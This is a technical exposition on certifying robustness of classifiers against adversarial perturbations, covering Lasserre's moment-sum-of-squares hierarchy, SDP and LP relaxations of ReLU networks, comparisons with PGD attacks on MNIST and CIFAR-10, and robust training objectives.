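The localising matrices impose stricter constraints at order 2. In the two-input example that introduced relaxations, the order-1 optimum averaged the points $(0.37, -1.37)$ and $(-1.37, 0.37)$. The average of $z_1^2$ is exactly 1, so this solution satisfies the order-1 constraint that the average of $1 - z_1^2$ is nonnegative. Order 2 also requires this average to be nonnegative when the points are weighted by squares such as $q^2$, with $q = z_1 - 0.37$. This weight is 0 at the first point and 3 at the second, where $1 - z_1^2 = -0.87$. The weighted average is $-1.30$, so order 2 rules out this solution.

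The dual problem looks for the smallest $t$ with an identity of the form

$$t - a(z) = \sigma_0(z) + \sum_i \sigma_i(z)\,g_i(z),$$

where each $\sigma$ is a sum of squares of polynomials, $\sigma_0$ has degree at most $2\kappa$ and the other $\sigma_i$ have degree at most $2\kappa - 2$. The right-hand side is non-negative at every permitted $z$, so $t$ is a valid upper bound. At order 1 the $\sigma_i$ are constants, namely the multipliers $\lambda_i$ of the previous section. The whole sequence of relaxations is called the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy, or Lasserre's hierarchy after the mathematician Jean-Bernard Lasserre.

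### The running example at order 2

The attack value $-(z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3)$ is highest at a corner of the cube, so it is enough to bound the corners, where $z_i^2 = 1$ and products simplify. For example, $(z_1z_2)(z_2z_3) = z_1z_3$. Let $p$, $r$ and $s$ stand for the moments of $z_1z_2$, $z_2z_3$ and $z_1z_3$. The rows and columns of the order-2 matrix for $1, z_1z_2, z_2z_3, z_1z_3$ then form the block

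$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & p & r & s \\ p & 1 & s & r \\ r & s & 1 & p \\ s & r & p & 1 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

Multiplying by the vector $(1,1,1,1)$ on both sides gives $4 + 4(p + r + s) \ge 0$. The order-1 optimum, $p = r = s = -\tfrac12$, makes the left side $-2$, so it is no longer allowed. The inequality simplifies to $p + r + s \ge -1$, so the relaxed attack value is at most 1.

The dual version of this argument is an identity that holds at every corner:

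$$1 + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3 = \tfrac14\,(1 + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3)^2.$$

Both sides equal 4 at $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1)$, and 0 at the other six corners. The left side is $1 - a(z)$ and the right side is a square, so $a(z) \le 1$. The expression inside the square has degree 2, so order 1 can't produce this proof.

This certifies the classifier with $m = 1.25$ and raises its certified radius from 0.913 to the true value of 1.118.

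### How high the order may have to go

With five inputs and all ten of their pairwise products, orders 1 and 2 both give a bound of 2.5, while the true maximum is 2. Order 2 still allows 2.5 because all its conditions hold when the product of any two different inputs averages $-\tfrac14$ and the product of any four different inputs averages $\tfrac38$. Order 3 gives the exact value.

The same pattern holds for any odd number $n$ of inputs. Monique Laurent proved that order $(n-1)/2$ is not enough, and *Sums of Squares on the Hypercube* (2014) strengthens that result. *Sparse sum-of-squares certificates on finite abelian groups* (2015) proves Laurent's conjecture that order $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ always suffices for quadratic functions on the corners. Classifiers with products of more than two inputs can need a higher order. For polynomials of degree $2d$ and odd $n$, *Tight Sum-of-Squares lower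 bounds for binary polynomial optimization problems* (2016) shows that some problems need order $(n + 2d - 1)/2$, which is order 4 for five inputs and products of four.

The order-1 bound can be close even when an exact answer requires a high order. With 101 inputs and all pairwise products, an exact answer requires order 51, but the order-1 bound is 50.5 and the true value is 50. The random weights at the end of the previous section are a worse case, because the order-1 bound is about 31% too high and Rajendran's result limits how much higher orders can tighten it.

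For the ball and the cube, the bounds never increase with the order and converge to $a^\star$, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. Schlosser (2025), in *Convergence rate for linear minimizer-estimators in the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy*, quotes an error bound of $O(\kappa^{-1/(2.5\,n\,c)})$ for general constraint sets, where $c \ge 1$ depends on the problem. For ten inputs and $c = 1$, halving this bound would require multiplying the order by $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. Most problems do much better and reach the exact value at some finite order, but determining that order in advance is computationally hard.

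### Recognising an exact answer

A rank test can show that the solver has found the exact value. The moment matrix of order $\kappa$ contains the one of order $\kappa - 1$ as a block, and is called a flat extension of it if the two have the same rank. If so, and if all constraints are at most quadratic, the moments come from an actual probability distribution on permitted points, with as many points as the rank. The attack values at these points average to $U \ge a^\star$, but none can exceed $a^\star$, so $U = a^\star$ and every point is a worst-case perturbation.

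The running example passes this test at order 2 if $z_1$ is fixed at 1. Fixing $z_1$ doesn't change the maximum attack value, because reversing all three signs leaves the attack value the same. Three worst corners remain, and an interior-point solver typically returns their average. The moment matrix for $1, z_2, z_3, z_2z_3$ then has 1 on the diagonal and $-\tfrac13$ elsewhere. This matrix and its block for $1, z_2, z_3$ both have rank 3.

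The points come from the vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Here $(1,1,1,1)$ is such a vector, which means that

$$\tilde{\mathbb E}\big[(1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_2z_3)^2\big] = 0.$$

The polynomial inside the square must be zero at every point of the distribution. It factors as $(1+z_2)(1+z_3)$, so $z_2$ or $z_3$ is $-1$, and the worst perturbations are $(1,-1,1)$, $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1)$. In larger problems, software solves such equations by computing eigenvalues.

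Schlosser's example, which minimises $-x_1 - x_2 + x_1x_2$ over $x_1, x_2 \in \{0, 1\}$, is the same problem in other coordinates. The true minimum is $-1$. The order-2 relaxation reaches it, passes the rank test and yields all three minimisers. The paper gives the order-1 bound as $-1.25$, but the solution it lists has value $-1.125$, which corresponds to the bound of 1.5 here.

### When the rank test fails

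The bound is still valid when the test fails, and it may even be exact. If $z_1$ is not fixed in the running example, six corners are optimal. The average of all six has rank 6 at order 2, but the order-1 block has only four rows, so the test fails even though the bound is already 1. The test passes at order 3, where the rank is still 6.

Comparing the bound with an attack is often simpler than testing the rank. In this example, PGD finds a perturbation of value 1 and the order-2 bound is also 1, so no perturbation does better and both values are exact. The comparison also avoids the need to choose a threshold for the rank, which arises because solvers return eigenvalues such as $10^{-7}$ instead of zero.

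Someone without a good attack can try the first moments, $\tilde{\mathbb E}[z_1], \dots, \tilde{\mathbb E}[z_n]$, as a perturbation. Schlosser proves that if there is only one worst perturbation, this point converges to it as the order rises. If there are several, the first moments approach an average of them, which may be a poor attack. With $z_1 = 1$, the average of the three worst corners is $(1, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, with attack value 0.56. Without fixing $z_1$, the average of all six is the clean input. Rounding each coordinate to its sign recovers a worst corner from the first average but not from the second. Adding a small random linear term to the attack value usually leaves a single worst perturbation.

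The first moments are always a permitted perturbation for a ball or a cube, but may not be for a non-convex set. In Schlosser's example, each coordinate must be 0 or 1, but the order-1 moments are $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34)$.

### The cost of order 2

For $n$ inputs, the moment matrix has $\binom{n+\kappa}{\kappa}$ rows and the problem has $\binom{n+2\kappa}{2\kappa}$ moments. For an image of 784 pixels this gives:

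| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the moment matrix | 785 | 308,505 |
| Distinct moments | 308,505 | 15.9 billion |
| Memory for one copy of the matrix | 5 MB | 761 GB |

Restricting the problem to corners removes only the 784 rows for squared terms, so the order-2 relaxation over all pixels at once is still too large for standard solvers. Practical methods apply it to small groups of inputs.

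### Splitting the matrix into groups

If the attack value is a sum of terms that each involve only a few inputs, one small moment matrix per group of inputs can replace the large one. Matrices whose groups overlap must agree on the moments they share. For the classifier with 50 separate copies of the running example, the full order-2 relaxation needs a matrix with 11,476 rows, while the sparse version needs 50 matrices with 10 rows each. The sparse version lowers the bound from 75 to the true value, 50.

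The sparse bounds still converge to $a^\star$ if the groups can be arranged so that each group's overlap with the union of the earlier groups lies inside a single earlier group. But at a fixed relaxation order, a sparse bound can be weaker than the full one because it drops the conditions that link different groups.

How much this saves depends on which variables are multiplied together. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) describes a chain in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours. At order 2, every group has two variables and its matrix has six rows, so a chain of 784 pixels would need 783 such matrices. If the features instead multiply pixels that are adjacent in a 28 × 28 image, the overlap rule requires some groups to contain at least 29 pixels, and their matrices have at least 465 rows. If every pair of pixels has its own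 feature, the pixels cannot be split into smaller groups.

Gursoy and Mansard built their software for training, which has to solve similar relaxations many times. On an order-1 problem with 384 variables in a narrow band, their software used 1.69 GiB of memory, compared with 164.07 GiB for a dense implementation. Most of the difference comes from an index array of about 164 GiB that the dense implementation built. The moment matrix itself would take about 1 MB.

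Their comparison using the same solver for both versions is more informative. The single large matrix was faster up to 64 variables, and the split version was 4.38 times as fast at 256. For groups of $w$ variables, tested with $w$ from 4 to 8, splitting became faster at about $32(w-1)$ variables in total. If the rule also held for groups of 29, the threshold would be 896 variables, so splitting a 784-pixel grid might not save time at order 1.

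### Adding order 2 only in places

Another way to save computation is to keep the order-1 moment matrix over all variables and add order-2 matrices for a few small groups of variables. The bound is at least as tight as the order-1 bound, and the method doesn't require the problem to be sparse.

Chen and colleagues tried this in 2020 on a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. They bounded its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit change in the input. Each added group had two variables.

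| Region | Lower bound from sampling | Order 1 | Partial order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 9.69 | 17.85 in 2,869 s | 14.56 in 12,246 s |
| Near one input | 8.20 | 16.07 in 4,217 s | 12.70 in 20,596 s |

In both cases, the partial relaxation closed about two fifths of the gap to the sampled value and took four to five times as long to solve. The sampled value is only the largest of 50,000 random tries, so the bounds may be closer to the true maximum than they appear in the table.

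The same four researchers generalized the idea in *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021). The user chooses the size of the groups of variables, called the level, and how many groups to add for each constraint, called the depth. Level 0 gives the order-1 relaxation, and a level equal to the number of variables gives the full order-2 relaxation. A group of eight variables adds a matrix with only 45 rows. In a test of eight rules for choosing the groups, no rule was best in all eight settings, but random selection performed best most often, in four of them.

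Their maximum cut results bear directly on attacks, because the attack value is twice the weighted cut minus the sum of the weights. The share of the gap that a method closes is therefore the same for both. These results use depth 1:

| Variables | Density of pairs | Best known cut | Order 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Gap closed | Time, order 1 and level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.25% | 564 | 629.2 | 581.3 | 564.6 | 99% | 4 s, 37 s |
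| 80 | 10% | 79 | 90.3 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 66% | 1 s, 38 s |
| 80 | 99% | 227 | 270.0 | 265.9 | 258.8 | 26% | 15 s, 128 s |
| 100 | 50% | 1,430 | 1,463.5 | 1,462.0 | 1,456.8 | 20% | 139 s, 460 s |

The largest problem was the easiest to tighten because few of its pairs interact. Dense problems and small ReLU networks improved much less. For every one of the networks with 15 or more hidden units, level 8 closed less than 8% of the gap at radius 0.1.

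For some dense problems, the bound stays loose even at level 8. In one with 125 variables, each 0 or 1, the best value is 154, but the bound is 2,073 at order 1 and still 1,613 at level 8. In a similar problem with 20 variables, the best value is 133, and level 8 lowers the bound from 363 to 184 in 25 seconds. Checking all $2^{20}$ corners (about a million) would give the exact answer and probably take less time.

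### Allowing a small error in the identity

A sum-of-squares identity that holds only approximately can still give a certificate. Suppose a solver returns 0.249 instead of $\tfrac14$ as the factor in the order-2 identity for the running example. At the corners, the two sides differ by $0.004\,(1 + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_3)$. The coefficients of this remainder add up to 0.016, so its absolute value is at most 0.016. The attack value is therefore at most 1.016, which still certifies the classifier with $m = 1.25$.

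Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2023), in *GloptiNets*, use this idea to avoid semidefinite programming. They train a small model whose output is always a square, and so never negative, to match the gap between the function and a candidate optimum. The sum of the absolute values of the mismatch's Fourier coefficients bounds the error. There are too many coefficients to sum, so the method samples them, and the certificate therefore holds only with a chosen probability, such as 98%. But the method handles polynomials with thousands of coefficients that are intractable for the competing sum-of-squares methods.

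## Adding a ReLU layer before the linear classifier

Most experiments that compare PGD with a relaxation use a linear classifier whose features come from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A hidden layer of ReLUs followed by a linear classifier is the simplest ReLU neural network. After training, the features are fixed functions of the input, and the classifier is linear in them.

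For a linear classifier on raw inputs, the dual-norm formula solves the worst-case problem exactly, so comparing convex relaxations with projected gradient descent would be uninformative. Using products of inputs as features makes the problem hard, but practical image classifiers rarely do this. ReLU networks are common, and their worst-case problem is also hard. The semidefinite relaxation requires quadratic constraints, which can describe a ReLU exactly.

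### Writing a ReLU as quadratic constraints

Let a unit have input $t$ and output $h = \max(0,t)$. Raghunathan and colleagues, in their paper on semidefinite relaxations, replace this formula with three conditions:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge t, \qquad h(h - t) = 0.$$

The last condition makes $h$ equal to either 0 or $t$, and the first two rule out the smaller value. Each $t$ is a linear function of the perturbation $z$, so all the conditions are at most quadratic in $z$ and $h$. Lifting then works as before, except that the matrix $M$ has a row for each hidden unit as well as for each input.

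In the vector form of the relaxation, $t$ and $h$ become vectors with $\langle h, h - t\rangle = 0$. This places $h$ on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $t$. The output that counts is the component of $h$ along the unit vector $u_0$, and on that sphere it is at most

$$\tfrac12\big(\langle t, u_0\rangle + \lVert t\rVert\big).$$

This is exactly the ReLU if $t$ lies along $u_0$. If $t$ tilts away from $u_0$, its length exceeds its component along $u_0$, so the relaxation allows too large an output.

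Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs and two units, $h_1 = \max(0, z_1+z_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, z_1 - z_2)$. Suppose the classifier's score is $b - h_1 - h_2$, the clean input is the origin with label +1, and each coordinate may change by at most 1. The attack value is then $h_1 + h_2 = z_1 + \max(|z_1|,|z_2|)$, which has a maximum of 2.

PGD can miss this maximum. Both units are off where $z_1 < -|z_2|$, a quarter of the square. The gradient is zero there, so PGD never moves if it starts in that region. It also usually stays at the clean input if it starts there, because most software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero. From the other three quarters of the square, it reaches the maximum of 2.

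For the relaxation, adding the two largest outputs gives $\langle z_1,u_0\rangle + \tfrac12(\lVert t_1\rVert + \lVert t_2\rVert)$. The first term is at most 1, and the second is at most $\sqrt2$ because $\lVert t_1\rVert^2 + \lVert t_2\rVert^2 = 2\lVert z_1\rVert^2 + 2\lVert z_2\rVert^2 \le 4$. The bound is therefore $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, which the relaxation attains when $z_1 = u_0$ and $z_2$ is a perpendicular unit vector.

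### Comparison with linear programming

A relaxation that uses only linear constraints takes less computation. If a unit's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the linear program (LP) keeps $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge t$ and adds a ceiling, the line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. In the example both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so the ceiling is $h \le \tfrac12 t + 1$. The two ceilings add up to $z_1 + 2$, so the LP bound is 3. With $b = 2.6$, the SDP certifies the classifier but the LP does not.

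For a single unit, the LP is at least as tight as the SDP. If $t$ lies between −1 and 3, then at $t = 1$ the LP allows an output of up to 1.5 and the SDP allows up to 1.62. The SDP does better with several units because it accounts for the inputs they share. In the example, the limit on $\lVert t_1\rVert^2 + \lVert t_2\rVert^2$ forces $t_2$ to be shorter when $t_1$ is longer, whereas the LP sets each unit's upper limit separately.

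This advantage grows with the number of inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for $n$ inputs and $k$ units whose weights are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The adversary maximizes the sum of the units' outputs and can move each input by at most 1 from the origin, so each unit's input lies between $-n$ and $n$. At $z = 0$ the LP allows every unit to output $n/2$, so its bound is at least $kn/2$.

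For the SDP, the vector picture gives a short proof. Each $h_j$ lies on a sphere with diameter $t_j$, so $\lVert h_j\rVert \le \lVert t_j\rVert$. With the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{j=1}^k \langle h_j,u_0\rangle \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \lVert t_j\rVert^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert\,\sqrt{n},$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. For random signs this factor is about $\sqrt k + \sqrt n$, so the SDP bound is at most of order $k\sqrt n + n\sqrt k$. When $k$ and $n$ are equal, the LP bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt n$.

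With 784 inputs and 784 units, the LP bound is at least 307,328, while the SDP bound is at most about 43,900. A random corner of the cube gives an attack value of about 8,800. The true maximum lies between the attack value and the SDP bound, so the SDP bound is at most about five times too high and the LP bound is at least seven times too high.

### A contest between SDP rounding and PGD

Awasthi and colleagues compared the two approaches as attacks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Their network had 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and ten outputs.

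With the ReLU layer, the relaxation is a different SDP, based on the identity $\max(0,t) = \tfrac12(t + |t|)$. How it handles $|t|$ depends on whether a larger ReLU output helps the adversary. If it does, the SDP writes $|t|$ as the maximum of $yt$ over $-1 \le y \le 1$, which adds an unknown $y$ and a product $yt$ that can be relaxed. If it doesn't, the adversary maximises $-|t|$, which is concave and needs only linear constraints. The full program has 1,809 vectors.

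The rounding step, a variant of Gaussian rounding, multiplies the random part of $z$ by a factor and divides the random part of $y$ by the same factor. This preserves the average of their products and keeps $y$ close to its limits. But it doesn't preserve the average of the terms $-|t|$, which randomness in $z$ tends to lower, so the guarantee for quadratic classifiers doesn't apply here without extra conditions on the SDP's solution.

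In the two-unit example, this SDP also gives 2.41. Its solution fixes $z_1$ at 1 and makes $z_2$ random. Every draw has attack value 2 after being clipped to the square.

For MNIST, Awasthi and colleagues trained the network to resist PGD with a limit of $\delta = 0.3$ per pixel. They ran PGD on the test images, then ran the SDP attack on a sample of the images where PGD succeeded and a sample of those where it failed. They repeated the procedure with $\delta = 0.01$, where PGD succeeded on only 138 test images.

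| δ | Images tested | SDP attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 random images where PGD succeeded | 297 |
| 0.3 | 800 random images where PGD failed | 244 |
| 0.01 | All 138 images where PGD succeeded | 138 |
| 0.01 | 100 images where PGD failed, ranked easiest | 45 |

The 100 images in the last row had the smallest gaps between their two highest scores, so the 45% success rate probably overstates what the attack would achieve on the rest. The 45 successes raise the number of images with known attacks from 138 to 183.

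To keep the rounded perturbations within the limit, the SDP used a smaller radius, 0.021 instead of 0.3 and 0.002 instead of 0.01.

### How strong the PGD baseline was

The 244 successes at $\delta = 0.3$ prove that this run of PGD missed many errors, but a thorough PGD attack might have found them.

Awasthi and colleagues identify the baseline as the attack of Mądry and colleagues, but don't give the number of steps or restarts in their account of the experiment. The earlier examples with too few steps and trapped starting points showed that both matter a great deal. Their own method drew many random roundings for each image and kept the best. The experiment didn't include the natural control, which would be to run PGD again on the same 800 images from new starting points and count how many of the 244 it found.

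The two attacks also used very different amounts of computation. One SDP took about 200 seconds on a four-core desktop computer. A gradient step on this network takes roughly 3.3 million arithmetic operations, so even at a billion operations per second, PGD could run about 60,000 steps in that time, enough for 600 restarts of 100 steps each.

The SDP attack may also have had an advantage because the network was trained specifically to resist PGD. However, the SDP attack targeted only the class with the second-highest score. Targeting all nine other classes would probably have found more errors, but would have taken about 208 days on 10,000 test images.

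The SDP also failed on three of the 300 images where PGD had succeeded, so running both is better than running either alone. With a fixed time budget, it would be reasonable to run PGD restarts for the first few seconds on each image and use the SDP only where they fail.

### Certificates for small networks in 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues measured how many images a relaxation can certify. They took three MNIST networks, none trained with their SDP, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that PGD made the network misclassify, then the share that each relaxation failed to certify. The gradient bound comes from the same researchers' earlier paper on certified defences.

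| Network trained with | PGD error | SDP | LP | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| An LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The LP and the gradient bound each worked well only on networks trained with that kind of bound. The LP is exact for a unit that stays on or stays off throughout the perturbation set. On a typical image, 20% of the units switched in the network trained with an LP bound, compared with 75% in the one trained with the gradient bound.

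The SDP left between 2% and 9% of images undecided. On the network trained against PGD, a stronger attack might succeed on some of them. After PGD, the true class's score exceeded the next highest by an average of 1.2 on images that the SDP couldn't certify, compared with 4.5 on those it could. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, and the LP took 5 minutes.

### When the relaxation is exact

The two-unit example shows that the SDP can be loose with a single hidden layer. Zhang proves that it is exact under certain conditions for the related problem of finding the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the hidden units' outputs within distance $\rho$ of a chosen target.

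For one unit with clean input $\hat x$ and target output $\hat h > 0$, the relaxation is exact if and only if

$$\rho \ge \hat h \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho < \frac{\hat h}{1 - \min\{0, \hat x/\hat h\}}.$$

With $\hat x = -1$ and $\hat h = 1$, it is loose for $\rho$ from ½ up to, but not including, 1:

| ρ | Smallest change | SDP lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.39 |
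| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\rho = 1$ the clean output of 0 is already close enough to the target, so the problem is trivial.

Zhang gives two sufficient conditions for a whole layer. The first is the trivial case. The second requires $\rho$ to be small compared with every target output, and the clean inputs to the units to be close enough to the target. It also uses the inverse of $WW^\top$, which exists only if the rows of the weight matrix $W$ are linearly independent. This is impossible for a layer with more units than inputs, so the result doesn't cover the MNIST network with 1,024 units and 784 inputs.

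Causing a misclassification is a limiting case of this problem, in which the target and $\rho$ both go to infinity. The relaxation is often loose in this limit, but it can still be used to find an attack. In one test on a network with 50 hidden units, the input taken from the relaxed solution caused a misclassification even at values of $\rho$ where the relaxation was loose.

Zhang tested the target problem on the first layers of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. With one layer, the relaxation was exact in all 1,000 instances at some values of $\rho$, but with two or more layers it was never exact. This is because a second layer replaces the ball around the target with a hyperboloid. Vectors that tilt away from $u_0$ to reach the hyperboloid's side can be about as short as the true solution, so the relaxation may return one of them instead.

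### From an attack to a bound by adding columns

The low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang connects the attack problem to the SDP through a series of intermediate problems. It factors the SDP matrix as $M = UU^\top$, where $U$ has $r$ columns, and optimises $U$ with a local optimiser. Each input and hidden unit is represented by a vector with $r$ coordinates. For 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, $M$ has 485,605 distinct entries, while $U$ has 9,850 when $r = 10$.

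With one column, every vector is a single number, and the relaxed problem is the attack problem itself. A local search at rank one therefore looks for an actual perturbation, as PGD does. But PGD changes only the input and computes the hidden units from it, while this search changes both and enforces the ReLU conditions as constraints. Adding columns loosens the relaxation until it matches the full SDP. In the two-unit example, the optimum is 2 at rank one and 2.41 at rank two.

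At an intermediate rank, the value that a local search finds is neither an attack nor a bound, so the certificate comes from the dual problem, which is the same at every rank:

1. Run the local optimiser at a low rank, starting at two or more, and keep the multipliers it returns for the constraints.
2. Build the dual matrix from these multipliers and compute its smallest eigenvalue.
3. If that eigenvalue is at or very near zero, return the dual value, minus a small correction for any negative part. This is a valid lower bound on the margin.
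4. Otherwise, add a column to $U$, use the eigenvector to move away from the current point, and repeat.

Chiu and Zhang prove that the eigenvector gives a direction of improvement, provided that no ReLU has an input of exactly zero. Guaranteeing in theory that the gap between the low-rank value and the dual bound closes may require a rank of order $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the total number of inputs and hidden units. In their experiments, a rank of at most 10 reduced the gap to about $10^{-8}$.

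The tested networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and were subjected to $\ell_2$ attacks. The table counts images out of the first 1,000 that each network classified correctly. The PGD column gives the number still classified correctly under attack, which is the most any certifier could certify. "With bounds" means that the SDP also included limits on each hidden unit's input, computed by linear programming.

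| Training | Radius | Survived PGD | Low-rank SDP with bounds | Without bounds | Branch and bound | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against PGD | 1.3 | 614 | 569 | 559 | 399 | 25 |
| Against PGD | 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 248 | 11 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 797 | 728 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 124 | 37 |

In these four rows, the low-rank SDP with bounds took between 38 and 156 seconds per image on a laptop. Branch and bound, with a limit of 300 seconds, took between 23 and 253 seconds. For the ordinary network, the SDP and PGD together left 5 images undecided at the smaller radius and 104 at radius 0.7.

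### Larger networks

Even low-rank methods become too slow for networks with tens of thousands of units. The usual alternative is bound propagation, which bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines and propagates these bounds back through the network. This gives a single linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The dual-norm formula gives the minimum of this function over the perturbation set.

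This method is loose for $\ell_2$ attacks because it computes the lines for a box that contains the ball, and the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slope of the linear function but uses a small SDP to recompute its constant term for the ball itself.

For example, suppose the attack value is $\sum_i \max(0, z_i)$ over $n$ inputs, and $z$ must stay in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1. The true maximum is $\sqrt n$. Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with the upper bound $\tfrac12 z_i + \tfrac12$. Over the ball, the slopes contribute at most $\tfrac12\sqrt n$ and the constants add $\tfrac12 n$. But since $\max(0,z_i) - \tfrac12 z_i = \tfrac12|z_i|$, the total constant can be reduced to the maximum of $\tfrac12\sum_i |z_i|$ over the ball, which is $\tfrac12\sqrt n$. The corrected bound is then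 $\sqrt n$, the true maximum. For 784 inputs, bound propagation gives 406 and the corrected bound is 28.

In general, the constant depends on one multiplier $\lambda$ per layer, much like the multiplier for a ball in the S-lemma. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so software can tune it by gradient steps without risking a false certificate. Chiu and colleagues prove that the new constant is the best possible for one ReLU layer and a ball centered at zero, where it can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter.

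They tested 200 images per network, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each percentage is the share of images that the network classified correctly and that either survived PGD or received a certificate. Times are per image, except in the last column.

| Network | Survived PGD | SDP-CROWN | Bound propagation (α-CROWN) | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
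| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 29% (0.02 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 77% (1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, medium (CNN-B) | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (8.7 s) | 33% (0.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |

The last column uses a much simpler certificate. It multiplies the radius by the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, and checks whether the product is smaller than the clean margin. Without hidden layers, this is the dual-norm formula. The times in this column are totals for the whole network because the factors are computed only once.

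The large CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, which makes it far too large for ordinary SDP solvers. However, Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to keep the product of layer norms small, which partly explains why the simplest method does so well. The results may be much worse on networks without such training.

SDP-CROWN also gives up some tightness for speed. On the fully connected MNIST network, the earlier low-rank SDP certified 53% of images, almost all of those that survived PGD, but needed about 18 minutes per image. A branch-and-bound method with extra cutting planes certified 41% in 173 seconds. The low-rank SDP is therefore the better choice for a small network when a long run time is acceptable.

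### Why solvers fail on deep networks

Depth creates a numerical problem as well as looser bounds. Interior-point solvers, the standard software for SDPs, rely on the existence of a feasible matrix whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. Without one, the primal and dual optima may differ, and the solver may stall or return wrong values. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that SDPs for deeper networks are less likely to have such a matrix.

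One cause is a hidden unit that stays off throughout the perturbation set. If the program includes an upper bound of zero on the unit's output, the matrix entry for the square of that output must be zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue, so one such unit is enough. Removing these units first would help, but finding all of them is nearly as hard as exact verification. Units with very small weights cause a milder version of the problem because their diagonal entries are small, and the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the smallest diagonal entry.

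Ueda and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. They first shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels and used very high precision to compute the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue could take. They then ran an ordinary-precision solver on full-size images, with 50 problems at each depth.

| Layers | Largest possible smallest eigenvalue | Original SDP solved | Solved without intermediate bounds |
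|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | about 0 | 14% | 100% |
| 12 | about 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | about 0 | 0% | 66% |

The last column shows the most effective remedy tried, which drops the upper and lower bounds on units after the input layer. The three ReLU conditions remain, so the program is still a valid relaxation. Allowing a small error in the condition $h(h-t)=0$ also helped, with 78% of problems solved at 12 layers, but it loosened the bound more. Rescaling the matrices or the weights made little difference.

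The eigenvalue correction described earlier can prevent a solver failure from producing a false certificate, but if the solver stalls far from the optimum, the bound may be too loose to use.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the intermediate bounds do more harm than good, because dropping them barely changed the optimal value. But they could measure that change only on problems that every method solved, which excludes nearly all the deep networks. Dropping the bounds had a larger effect in other experiments. When Raghunathan and colleagues removed the same constraints, their SDP failed to certify more than 90% of images. In Chiu and Zhang's tests, leaving out the bounds lost only 19 certificates on the PGD-trained network at radius 1.5, but 194 on the ordinary network at radius 0.7. It therefore makes sense to drop the bounds only when the solver fails to converge with them.

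## Choosing a robust training objective

For a linear classifier on raw inputs, the dual-norm formula turns the robust training objective into a convex function of the weights. Gradient methods can minimise this function, but a common method that alternates between attacks and training may never converge. Where no formula exists, the training loss must use either an attack, which understates the worst case, or a relaxation, which overstates it.

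### The exact worst case inside the loss

The worst perturbation lowers the margin $m_i = y_i(w^\top x_i + b)$ of every example by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. The logistic and hinge losses never fall when the margin shrinks, so their robust versions are

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1 + e^{-m_i + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\; 1 - m_i + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\}.$$

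Both are convex in $w$ and $b$, because each term is a convex, non-decreasing function of $-m_i + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$, which is itself convex.

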